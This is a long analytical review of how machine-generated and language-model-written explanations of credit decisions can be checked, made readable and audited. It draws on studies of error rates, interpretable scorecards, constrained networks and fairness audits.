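Phi-2 reversed the directions of three factors and left out the loan amount, whose attribution was nearly three times the next largest. It also mentioned age, which wasn't among the four factors in the prompt and presumably came from the applicant's file. It wrote that the case resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership, although the prompt contained no other cases.

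Pratama and Tseng blame Phi-2's mistakes on general assumptions about credit, such as that young borrowers are risky and venture loans are speculative. This doesn't explain the mistake about income, because on their account Phi-2 would have treated a high income as favorable, as the attribution did. A simpler explanation is that Phi-2 had been told the risk was high and presented everything it mentioned as a reason for that.

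They also conclude that careful prompting can't guarantee an accurate explanation. They say their prompt tells the language model to translate the evidence and not draw its own inferences, but the template they print has no such instruction. In it, they tell Phi-2 that it is a credit risk officer and ask for a recommendation, both of which invite the model to use its own judgement. A stricter prompt might have worked better, but this one stated the correct directions plainly, and Phi-2 still contradicted at least some of them.

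This was a single case with an old and very small language model. It shows that such errors can happen but not how often. Pratama and Tseng say they would need to check several hundred explanations to estimate a rate.

### What rewording can't repair

A language model that reworded every attribution perfectly would still pass on the attribution's weaknesses. Pratama and Tseng measured how consistently each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk across 100 applicants. The loan's size relative to income moved the risk in its more common direction for 79% of them, the loan grade for 76%, the loan amount for 59% and income for only 53%, so income raised the predicted risk almost as often as it lowered it.

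That may be correct, since the effect of an income can depend on the size of the loan. But then general knowledge about income is a poor guide to its role in a particular decision, and a lender can't write "your income was too low" whenever income has a large attribution. Pratama and Tseng think the changing directions partly caused Phi-2's errors. This seems doubtful, because the attribution already gave the direction for this applicant.

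Averaging SHAP and LIME adds another problem, because they ranked this model's inputs very differently. Only one input was in the top three of both, and home ownership, which LIME ranked first, came eleventh under SHAP. The average of the two rankings may not reflect either method's account of the model. The four factors in the prompt also made up only 72% of the total attribution on average, so the prompt left out more than a quarter of it.

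An accurate explanation can hide the reason an applicant most needs to know. A past default on the credit bureau's records was one of the most important inputs in a logistic regression trained on the same data, but it ranked sixteenth out of 17 in the combined model. Pratama and Tseng attribute the difference to the loan grade, an internal rating from A to G that already reflects the applicant's bureau history and interest rate. The combined model gets most of this information from the grade and hardly uses the default record directly.

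A language model would then tell an applicant with a past default that her loan grade counted against her, without mentioning the default. This explanation would describe the credit model accurately, but it wouldn't help her find an error in her credit record. It would also come close to telling her that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards, which Regulation B doesn't accept as a specific reason. To give her a useful reason, the lender would also have to explain how it arrived at the grade.

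### How often larger models get it wrong

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report error rates, which a single case can't provide. One of their four public datasets contains 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s. The others cover employees in Saudi Arabia, school students in Portugal and law students in the United States. For each dataset, they trained a tree-based model, selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions and computed SHAP values.

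Five language models then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words for each person. The prompt included the person's data, averages for people with favourable predictions, and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, with whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. A sixth language model listed the claims in each explanation without seeing the SHAP values, and the researchers compared its list with the correct answers. The first three columns of results are for the German loans.

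| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct order of importance | Correct directions, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 71.2% |

Each loan applicant's explanation had three factors, and GPT-4o mini got the direction of more than one of them wrong on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about one such error in every 17 explanations. Even at that rate, a lender that sent 100,000 explanations a year would make about 6,000 of these errors.

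In 86% of the direction errors across the four datasets, a model gave something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. This fits the simpler account of Phi-2's mistakes. The two smallest models made this error on more than half of the favourable factors they had to explain, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3%.

On the German loans, 43% of the direction errors involved three facts that sound bad but that the credit model counted in an applicant's favour: having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. An explainer is therefore least reliable when the credit model does something unexpected, which is also when an applicant most needs an accurate explanation.

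The prompt contributed to the problem because it ranked factors by the size of their SHAP values, regardless of whether they helped or hurt the student. For a third of the students, all three factors were favourable, so the language model had to explain a bad prediction with no unfavourable factors. Both Mistral models invented difficulties. One explanation referred to "challenges in the past", though the student had never failed a class.

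A lender could avoid much of this by giving the language model only the factors that raised the risk, since a refusal letter doesn't have to mention the others. The lender would also have to withhold the rest of the file, or the language model might take other facts from it, as Phi-2 probably did with age.

Saving money is a weak reason to use the less accurate models. At the prices Van den Bulck and colleagues list, a 250-word explanation from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the five, costs roughly a quarter of a cent to generate, plus the charge for the prompt. Privacy is a better reason, because a lender can run some small models itself instead of sending applicants' files to another company.

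### Errors that affect some groups more than others

Van den Bulck and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the explanations were equally good for different groups. They wrote three versions of each prompt. One gave the person's true sex, age or other protected characteristics, one left these out, and one gave a false value for a characteristic. The prediction models never used these characteristics.

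Accuracy differed between groups even when the language model ignored which group a person belonged to. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important factor counted for or against the person in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's.

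With the German loans, GPT-4o mini similarly tended to rank the applicant's checking account first, whatever the SHAP values were. The checking account was the main factor less often for women, so the model identified the main factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men. Leaving sex out of the prompt wouldn't solve such problems, because they come from other facts in the file.

Protected characteristics had more effect on what the language models included and their tone. When the prompt gave law school applicants' race, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the 38% to 10%. The statement was true, but it used up some of the 250 words. With race in the prompt, explanations for non-white applicants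 covered 15% of the less important factors, compared with 28% without it. In the loan data, GPT-4o mini wrote slightly more negatively about applicants over 30 when the prompt gave their age as 25.

The two most accurate models showed no significant group differences in accuracy, and leaving out the protected characteristics removed their group differences in content and tone. A lender therefore has reason to use one of these models and leave those characteristics out. With only 100 people per dataset, though, the researchers could have missed smaller differences.

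### True reasons that lead to bad advice

Applicants may use an explanation to decide what to change before they apply again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests whether this would work, using computer access rules and US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program can run these rules on every possible case and find exactly which changes would reverse a refusal, though they are not credit models.

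The public housing rules exclude families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a home they could live in. When Gemma 4 12B had to explain why a family with both problems was refused, it mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

An explanation passes Arunkumar's test if some change to the facts it cites, other than to what the person asked for, would reverse the decision. A reason for refusal is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, but no longer does if any fact is removed from the set. An explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason.

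This rule explains the two letters to the applicant with the short credit history. Her short history and high card use form one reason, and her delinquency and recent inquiries form another. The letter that cites the delinquency and the inquiries gives the second reason in full but nothing from the first, while the letter that cites the delinquency and the card use gives one factor from each.

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. The models saw the rules, the case and the decision, and most wrote two to four sentences. For refusals with several reasons, the share of these short explanations that passed ranged from 23% for Gemma 3 12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The task became harder with more reasons. When there were four or more, the average pass rate was 84% for the five frontier models and 12% for the eleven smallest models.

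Checking whether the stated reasons were true did little to identify the explanations that failed. Three language models acting as judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. GPT-6 Luna did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved. Given one explanation that passed and one that failed, its ratings would rank the passing one higher about 97% of the time, compared with 62% for its correctness ratings.

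Asking for every rule behind the refusal also raised the pass rate, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Asking three small models to say what the person should change made almost no difference. More than 80% of their explanations then proposed a specific change, but making exactly that change led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time.

Credit advice could be worse than this, because a neural network has no written rules to put in the prompt. Without the rules, the pass rate of Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, fell from 97% to 58%. But a credit score usually depends on many entries that can partly make up for one another, so an applicant just below the cut-off may need only one improvement. The danger is greatest for applicants with several serious problems. Arunkumar points out that a notice can follow the commentary to Regulation B by giving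 no more than four reasons and still leave out one that would be enough for another refusal.

### Checking the text before sending it

Pratama and Tseng recommend that lenders check each explanation after the language model has written it. They propose three tests:

1. Membership: every factor in the text must be one of the factors supplied.
2. Direction: the text must agree with the attribution on whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
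3. Coverage: the text must mention the factor with the largest attribution.

If the text fails any of these tests, the lender discards it and uses a program that fills in a fixed template with approved phrases for the main factors. Phi-2's explanation fails all three tests because it mentions age, reverses the direction of three factors' effects and omits the loan amount.

Pratama and Tseng say the checks are automatic and don't need another language model. That is hard to believe for ordinary prose, which can express a direction in many ways ("despite your income", "your income was not enough"). Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model to extract the claims and then checked 100 of its results by hand. Six contained an error, but only one of these was a wrong direction. Extraction this accurate would be enough to catch most of the mistakes in their explanations. A false alarm would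 do little harm, since the applicant would just receive a plainer letter.

A lender with a template good enough to fall back on might reasonably use it for everyone. A US notice needs only a few specific phrases, and a program that copies them from an approved list can't misstate whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, or bring in the applicant's age. A language model is more useful where the law requires a fuller explanation, as in the European Union, or where a credit model has too many inputs for a standard list. Even then, the lender could have the language model draft a sentence for each factor in advance, have people review the sentences, and use an ordinary program to select the ones for each letter. The letters would be less personal but much easier to control.

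The three checks also miss a good deal. An explanation can pass the coverage test by naming a single factor, although Regulation B requires all the principal reasons. A lender could easily make this test stricter, but checking claims about why a factor mattered would be harder. Van den Bulck and colleagues print an explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which every value, direction and rank is correct. It includes the claim that a low account balance "signals limited financial cushion, which raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments". The SHAP values show only that the balance raised the predicted risk. The concerns are a harmless-sounding confabulation, and a US lender has no duty to include them.

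All three tests compare the text with the attribution, not with the credit model, so an explanation that repeats the attribution's errors will pass. An explanation that cites the loan grade but leaves out the default behind it will also pass. Differences in how much explanation each group receives don't show up in any single letter, so a lender has to compare many.

Advice in an explanation should be tested separately. The explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that the applicant ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48, because 18 months was the average among approved applicants. Nothing in the prompt showed that this would change the decision. The lender could test this by changing the term in the application, along with any entries that depend on it, such as the monthly payment, and running the credit model again. If the model would still refuse the loan, the lender should leave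 out the advice.

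## Credit models that can be read without a separate explainer

Lenders need most of these checks because the credit model and its explanation are separate, so the explanation can misdescribe the model. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use models whose own calculation is the explanation.

### Does an incomplete explanation have to be wrong?

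Rudin argued that if a post-hoc explanation matched a network's output for every possible applicant, the lender could use the explanation as the model and discard the network. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong for some applicants, and the lender may not know which. She also argued that readable models are usually about as accurate as unreadable ones on data like credit files, where each input has a clear meaning.

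The dilemma is a strong argument against proxy models, simpler models that stand in for a network when the lender needs reasons. LIME builds a small proxy around each applicant. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues used an improved version of LIME to explain a neural network. On average, its linear models accounted for 90% of the variation in the network's output close to each applicant, so even there the explanations missed about a tenth.

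The dilemma is less convincing when applied to a claim about a single decision. The statement "The network would have approved you if you had been using 40% of your card limits" leaves out almost everything about the network, but it can be exactly true, and anyone who can run the network can check it. Even a letter based on the simplest scorecard is incomplete, because it names only a few factors.

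Incomplete explanations more often go wrong in which factors they select. Calling two factors the *principal* reasons means that they mattered more than everything left out of the letter, and in the earlier example, three correct attributions led to three different letters. With a readable model, the lender still has to choose which factors to list, but a reviewer can see what was left out without running experiments. This advantage is useful, though smaller than the one Rudin claimed.

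Rudin also argued that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. Madsen and colleagues use the same point against post-hoc explanations, citing research in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned opposite effects to the same input. This is also a problem for readable models. A lender using one scorecard might refuse an applicant mainly for her card use, while a lender using an equally accurate scorecard might refuse her mainly for her short credit history. Each refusal letter would accurately describe the scorecard behind it, but the reasons the applicant received would depend on which scorecard the lender had picked.

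### Scorecards, curves and constrained networks

A points scorecard divides each input into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points. Lenders usually get the points by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. An applicant passes if their points add up to at least a set cutoff, say, 90.

| Factor | Her band | Her points | Most points possible | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
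| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Share of card limits in use | 80% or more | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Recent inquiries | 4 or more | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Her total is 45, which is simply the sum of her points. She lost the most points on card use. The scorecard also shows that the best band for card use would bring her to 95 and get her approved, while the best band for account age would bring her only to 80, too few for approval. Lenders often scale the points so that a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment. If 20 points doubled the odds, the 50 points she lost on card use would correspond to odds lower by a factor of 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7.

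The last column uses points below maximum, which *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* describes as an industry standard. This method compares her with an applicant who gets the maximum points on every factor. The commentary to Regulation B describes comparisons with average applicants, which could put her factors in a different order. A lender with a scorecard still has to choose a comparison, but nobody can dispute how many points she got for each factor.

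An additive model replaces the bands with curves:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that the lender can print and inspect. The curve for card use might be flat up to 30%, rise steeply to 80% and then level off. An input's contribution is f(x) − f(r), where x is the applicant's value and r is the reference applicant's. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs can be replaced, would give the same answer because no input's effect depends on another input.

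If two inputs interact, the lender can add a term for the pair. The penalty of 4 for a short history combined with high card use would then be a single term in the model, and the lender could explain in a letter that the two together led to the refusal. If the lender wanted to name only one, it would still have to decide which.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If card balance and card use rise and fall together, training could put most of the weight on either one and produce nearly the same scores. The curves would accurately show which input the model used, but that choice could depend on small chance differences in the training data. One remedy is to group related inputs. A team at Duke that included Rudin built a two-layer additive model that gives each group its own sub-score, then combines the sub-scores in the second layer. A letter can then name the group. Davis and colleagues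 consider the model easy to interpret but note that experts have to choose the groups.

Equifax's NeuroDecision is a layered neural network constrained so that raising any one input can move the predicted risk in only one direction. Equifax constrains the combined effect of each input along all its paths through the network. A simple alternative is to reverse the inputs that lower risk and then allow no negative weights. Equifax takes the expected direction of each input's effect from an analysis of the data before training, then checks it for every consumer in the sample across the input's whole range.

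This constraint makes the network only partly readable. Nobody could tell from its weights how many points a delinquency takes off, but a reviewer would know that a delinquency never helps. The best value of each input is at one end of its range, so the lender can easily construct a perfect applicant for comparison. But the constraint doesn't determine how to divide the effect of an interaction between the inputs. The network in the earlier example, which penalises a short history and high card use only in combination, has this problem even though it satisfies the constraint.

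### Equifax's comparison of the alternatives

The *Comparative Analysis* paper, presented at Edinburgh, tests NeuroDecision against several alternatives. Its six authors work for Equifax, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The first proxy used for a NeuroDecision network was a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs. Consumers who scored 400 on the network scored anywhere from 348 to 563 on the proxy. The two models' leading reasons for the scores differed in content or order for 95% of consumers. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was card use, which wasn't among the network's top four.

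This is good evidence against proxies, but the 95% figure overstates the problem because it includes lists that differ only in order. The paper also counts similar reasons as different. In its worst example, the two lists are counted as having nothing in common, but one includes "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" and the other "Number of Accounts 30 Days Delinquent".

The researchers then compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network on subprime car loans. Both used the same 56 inputs, but the unconstrained network gave people *higher* scores the more money they had past due. On European personal loans, an unconstrained tree-based model similarly gave some applicants higher scores for larger loan payments relative to their income. The researchers applied SHAP to these models and called the explanations nonsensical.

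But those explanations may well have been faithful. The unconstrained models did reward some signs of debt, and SHAP helped to expose it. The Equifax researchers conclude that the problem is how a model is built, not how it is explained. Their results support constraining credit models but are not evidence that SHAP describes unconstrained models inaccurately. The paper also reports that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reasons differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order. Two models that score people differently can have different reasons, so this figure is not an error rate.

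The paper ends with the claim that a consumer who acts on NeuroDecision's reasons will always improve her score. But the constraint guarantees only that if she improves one input and nothing else changes, her score won't fall, and it may stay the same. If one action changes several inputs, her score could rise or fall.

### What readability costs in accuracy

On the European loans, the constrained network was almost as accurate as the tree-based model, with a Gini coefficient of 0.421 against 0.424. The Gini coefficient measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It can be converted into the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid:

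AUC = (Gini + 1) / 2

The two models' AUCs were therefore 71.05% and 71.2%. The constrained network used 30 inputs and the tree-based model used 80.

Davis and colleagues, one of whom works for the credit scoring company FICO, compared a wider range of models. They used data that FICO had released for a public challenge on explainable machine learning. The data cover 10,459 borrowers who received home equity credit lines between 2000 and 2002, with 23 inputs for each borrower. About half had fallen at least 90 days behind, far more than in an ordinary portfolio. The table gives results for six of the models.

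| Model | Readable | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, based on a summary risk score | Yes | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Shallow decision tree | Yes | 72.3% | 74.2% |
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Random forest of 140 trees | No | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Neural network, first coding of inputs | No | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Neural network, second coding of inputs | No | 74.8% | 81.4% |

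The best network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the additive model. Each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 or 1.0 points, so the gap may be due to chance. Testing both models on the same borrowers could, however, make the gap more certain than those errors suggest. The network rejected 28.3% of the borrowers who repaid, compared with 30.3% for the additive model, but it also accepted slightly more of those who fell behind.

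Davis and colleagues emphasise that the network scores 4 points higher than the single rule, which they consider economically important in such a large market. But the additive model, which is also readable, gains 3.4 of those 4 points. Much of the gap therefore comes from choosing a very simple model to represent readable ones. The single rule isn't fully readable anyway, because it classifies applicants by whether an outside risk score is below 72 and doesn't show how that score was calculated.

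How the inputs were coded mattered as much as the type of model. The more accurate network received each input as a weight of evidence, a number based on how often past borrowers in the same band had repaid. A network given a separate yes-or-no entry for each band was no more accurate than the additive model. A study that prepares the data carefully for only one of its models could easily find an accuracy gap in either direction.

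The choice of test data matters too. Davis and colleagues repeatedly set aside a random fifth of their borrowers for testing, so the training and test data came from the same period. Equifax also tested its car loan models on later borrowers. The unconstrained network did better on the data used to develop it but worse on the later data, and Equifax reports the same pattern in every such comparison it has made. A flexible model can learn patterns that disappear when the economy changes, and testing on a random sample from the same period won't reveal this. This finding favours Equifax's product, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

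None of these comparisons measures how much accuracy a lender with thousands of raw inputs would lose by using a readable model. FICO's 23 inputs were already summaries of credit files, which leaves fewer patterns for a network to learn. Davis and colleagues expect complex models to improve accuracy more on lenders' larger datasets.

### The case that lenders and vendors make for complex models

Zest AI, which sells machine-learning credit models, takes the opposing view in *Model Explainability* (2025). It argues that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning and that even simple models have a few dozen inputs, many of them hard-to-interpret ratios. A large weight may also have little practical effect if applicants hardly differ on that input. Lenders therefore already use computers to work out the reasons after a decision, whatever kind of model they use.

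This largely describes what lenders do. But calculating reasons from a scorecard, even by computer, differs from estimating them for a network because a reviewer can repeat the scorecard calculation by hand and get the same points.

Zest AI also argues that a less accurate model harms borrowers, either by approving loans they can't repay or by refusing people who could. It says that switching to its more accurate models has in many cases raised approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing the risk of default. This is the company's own claim, and it measures the gain over a lender's old model, not the accuracy lost by choosing a readable one. A well-built additive model might have achieved much of the same improvement, as one did on FICO's data.

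Zest AI says its reasons are accurate because it calculates them with Shapley-based methods from the model itself, not from an approximation. It tested eight reasons from one of its models by giving refused applicants the values of approved borrowers for the inputs behind each reason. The scores improved by 15% to 53% on average, and the tested reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. This shows that the inputs affected the score, but almost any input that counts against an applicant would pass such a test. To establish that these were the principal reasons, the company would also have to test the reasons it left out.

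Davis and colleagues similarly argue that lenders can use complex models if they give each audience a suitable explanation. For 99% of the people in their test data, they found changes that would get a rejected applicant approved or keep an approved applicant's approval in place. Their work on LIME also illustrates how hard such models are to explain well. They listed 12 logical constraints that rule out impossible files. Ordinary LIME generated altered files that violated an average of 2.6 of these constraints, and files from the improved version still violated 2.0.

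### Language models built to be readable

Scorecards and additive models need a fixed list of inputs, so they can't work directly with text. Guide Labs, the company behind Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, has tried to build readability into a language model called Steerling-8B. Most of the model consists of ordinary network layers. Before it chooses a word, however, it has to rewrite its final activation as a sum of concepts, each with its own direction. The score for any possible next word is then

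score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The three parts add up exactly, as the terms of an additive credit model do. The labels come from a library of 33,732 concepts, which the researchers built by having language models tag text and then grouping the tags. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these concepts have names before training begins, and the model has to use them to produce its output. For each word, it uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.

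After its final training, concepts accounted for 89% of the scores by size. This figure overstates how much of the scores people can interpret, because it includes unlabelled concepts, which have no description. The labels are also imperfect. People who saw only the words most typical of a concept recognised a clear idea in 55% of cases and found 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, machine-written labels fitted these words about as well as labels written by people.

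A concept may also carry information that its label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution would be correct, but the label would leave out part of the reason for it. In a lending model, a concept with a harmless label could carry information about a protected characteristic in the same way. The researchers train the model to keep labelled and unlabelled concepts separate, but their measure of overlap nearly doubled during the final stage of training.

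The loss in capability is hard to judge. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six comparable models ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of the five models in that comparison. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability may not explain the difference. Comparing smaller models trained with and without the concept layer, the researchers found no sign that the loss grew with scale.

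These benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not credit decisions. The design also explains only the last step, from concepts to words. If such a model read an applicant's bank statements and activated a concept labelled "unstable income", the lender could calculate exactly how much that concept affected the output. The lender would still have to attribute the concept to parts of the text to find out which transactions activated it. Training the model on text with hidden words makes that attribution easier to test, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

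## What an audit can take from a machine explanation

A lender can print every weight in a scorecard and still not know that it turns down one group of applicants far more often than another. An audit is an examination by someone other than the model's builder. For any kind of credit model, the auditor has four questions to answer:

1. Which inputs moved this decision?
2. Was the reason in the letter the one that led to the refusal?
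3. Does the model disadvantage a protected group?
4. Do the findings on the cases the auditor examined hold for the rest?

Explanations are most useful for finding the inputs that moved a decision. For the other questions, the auditor mostly needs different evidence.

### The inputs and the stated reason

An attribution gives the auditor a list of inputs to test first. A network with 100 inputs has 100 single inputs and 4,950 pairs to test, so knowing that five inputs probably mattered saves a lot of work. The actual evidence comes from rerunning the model on altered copies of the application. The auditor should also change a few inputs that the attribution ranks low, because otherwise the test can't reveal a factor that the attribution wrongly left out.

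Rerunning the model won't show whether the file was correct. If the credit bureau recorded a $3,000 card limit as $300, the network did respond to high card use, and a faithful explanation would repeat the error. The auditor has to compare the file with the card issuer's records to catch it.

A reason can also explain the score correctly without explaining the refusal, because many lenders combine the score with fixed rules and human judgement. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which came out of discussions among large banks, warns that testing the scoring model on its own won't show how much these other steps limit or override it.

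Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. The network also gives one applicant with a new job a low score because of her card use, and her refusal letter gives card use as the reason. If the auditor lowers her card use and reruns only the network, she passes and the letter looks right, but if the auditor reruns the whole decision, the lender still refuses her because of her job. The auditor therefore needs the lender's rules, the order in which it applied them and any notes by the employees who handled the application.

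### Accurate letters and unequal approval rates

In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It refuses everyone who uses more than half of their card limits and tells them by letter that the reason is "high utilisation", the industry's term for high card use.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approvals | 600 | 420 |
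| Refusals | 400 | 580 |
| Letters that correctly say "high utilisation" | 400 | 580 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% |

All 980 letters are accurate. If the auditor reran each refusal with lower card use, every applicant would pass. But each letter concerns one person, and approved applicants don't get one, so even counting the letters by group wouldn't show each group's refusal rate. If 1,450 people in group B had applied, 580 refusals would be a rate of 40%, the same as in group A.

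The gap appears when the auditor compares approval rates among all applicants. Group B's rate is 0.70 times group A's. The difference of 18 percentage points is about eight times its standard error of 2.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor needs to know each applicant's group, and lenders that don't record this have to estimate it.

The gap doesn't prove that the lender's rule is unjustified. Suppose people in group B typically have lower card limits. A balance of $1,200 is 40% of a $3,000 limit but 60% of a $2,000 limit, so the lender would approve one person and refuse another who owes the same amount. To check whether the rule is justified, the auditor can compare default rates among borrowers who only just passed. If 6% of them default in group A and 3% in group B, the lender is holding group B to a stricter standard than repayment justifies. The auditor has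 to use approved borrowers near the cut-off because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused.

Explanations can help an auditor find the cause of a gap between groups. If the auditor averages the attributions for each group, card use will stand out as the input behind the gap. But the auditor first has to know who belongs to each group and measure the gap.

A matched-pair test answers the narrower question of whether a decision changes when the auditor submits the same application twice and changes only something that signals the applicant's group. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had the language model Gemma 3 12B act as a mortgage underwriter on 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically white or typically Black. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white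 names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It decided the two applications differently in 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

This is good evidence that the names made no difference to the decisions. But the lender with the card-use rule would pass the same test, since it treats any two people with the same card use alike. An auditor who ran only matched pairs would miss the difference between 60% and 42%.

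### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An auditor who finds such a gap can ask whether the lender had a better option. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes this option, in legal terms, as an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases because, as Rudin also noted, many different models usually predict about equally well. The improvement may be small, though, and the lender still has to find the alternative.

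One way to search begins with an explanation. The lender works out which input contributes most to the gap, then removes or adjusts it. The other way is to have a program train many models with different inputs and settings and compare them. Some of these models can have a training goal that penalises the gap directly:

training goal = prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' average scores

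If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ shrinks the gap but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In its 2023 research on credit models, FinRegLab found that automated searches produced more accurate models with smaller disparities than identifying and adjusting the inputs behind the gap did.

The next table continues the invented example. Each model approves 51% of all applicants.

| Model | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | B's rate divided by A's | Defaults among approved borrowers |
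|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 4.0% |
| Card use removed | 56% | 46% | 0.82 | 4.9% |
| Best alternative from the search | 55% | 47% | 0.85 | 4.0% |

Removing card use narrows the gap but also discards information about who will repay. The best alternative might keep card use and combine it with the size of the balance. Nobody could discover this alternative from an explanation of the current model, however faithful.

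When a lender tries hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap is small partly by chance, so the lender should test the model on later applicants. FinRegLab reports that lenders hesitate to use some of these techniques without clearer rules, because the techniques use data on race, sex and other protected characteristics in ways that older methods don't. Lenders also have less legal reason to look for a model with a smaller gap now that the CFPB has deleted the effects test from Regulation B.

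### From a sample to every decision

Suppose an auditor draws 300 refusal letters at random from 100,000, reruns each decision and finds no false reasons. If a share p of all the letters were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the letters are false, but nearly 1,000 of them still could be. The result is much weaker for unusual applicants. If only 15 of the 300 had short credit histories, the auditor can't use the same calculation to rule out an error rate of 18% among such people. An auditor who suspects a problem with short histories should sample more of them. The auditor should also choose the sample, and has to repeat the test when the lender changes its model.

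An attribution implies something about similar applicants as well as the one it was made for, so outsiders could pool many people's decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that this can require an impractically large number of cases, especially for models with many inputs, because each explanation applies only to applicants close to the one it describes. Suppose a model has 20 unrelated inputs, and an explanation covers half the range of each. A random applicant then has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of falling inside that region, so the auditor would almost never find a second applicant to test the explanation on.

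*XAudit* (2022) is more optimistic. In its experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases still took many. But it leaves approximate and incorrect explanations, the ones an auditor needs to worry about, to future work. An auditor who can run the model on invented files avoids most of the difficulty, because they don't have to wait for a similar applicant.

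### When the lender chooses the explanation

The lender usually supplies the explanations that the auditor examines. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes them nearly worthless when the two sides' interests conflict. A developer debugging their own model wants the most informative explanation available, but a lender explaining a refusal would prefer one that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

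According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Explanations are only summaries, which vary with the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. The lender makes all of these choices, many of which are defensible. An outsider can't object that the lender picked the wrong explanation, because there is no correct one to compare it with.

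Their experiments show how much explanations of the same decision can vary. On a public set of German loan data with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different sets of changes that would each have reversed the decision for any one person. Fewer than half of the changes that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. In a constructed example with two groups of people, switching the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one input to another.

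In one study of medical data, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An auditor therefore can't tell from how an explanation looks whether the model has learned anything. Other researchers have shown that suppliers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but auditors would face this problem even if no supplier did.

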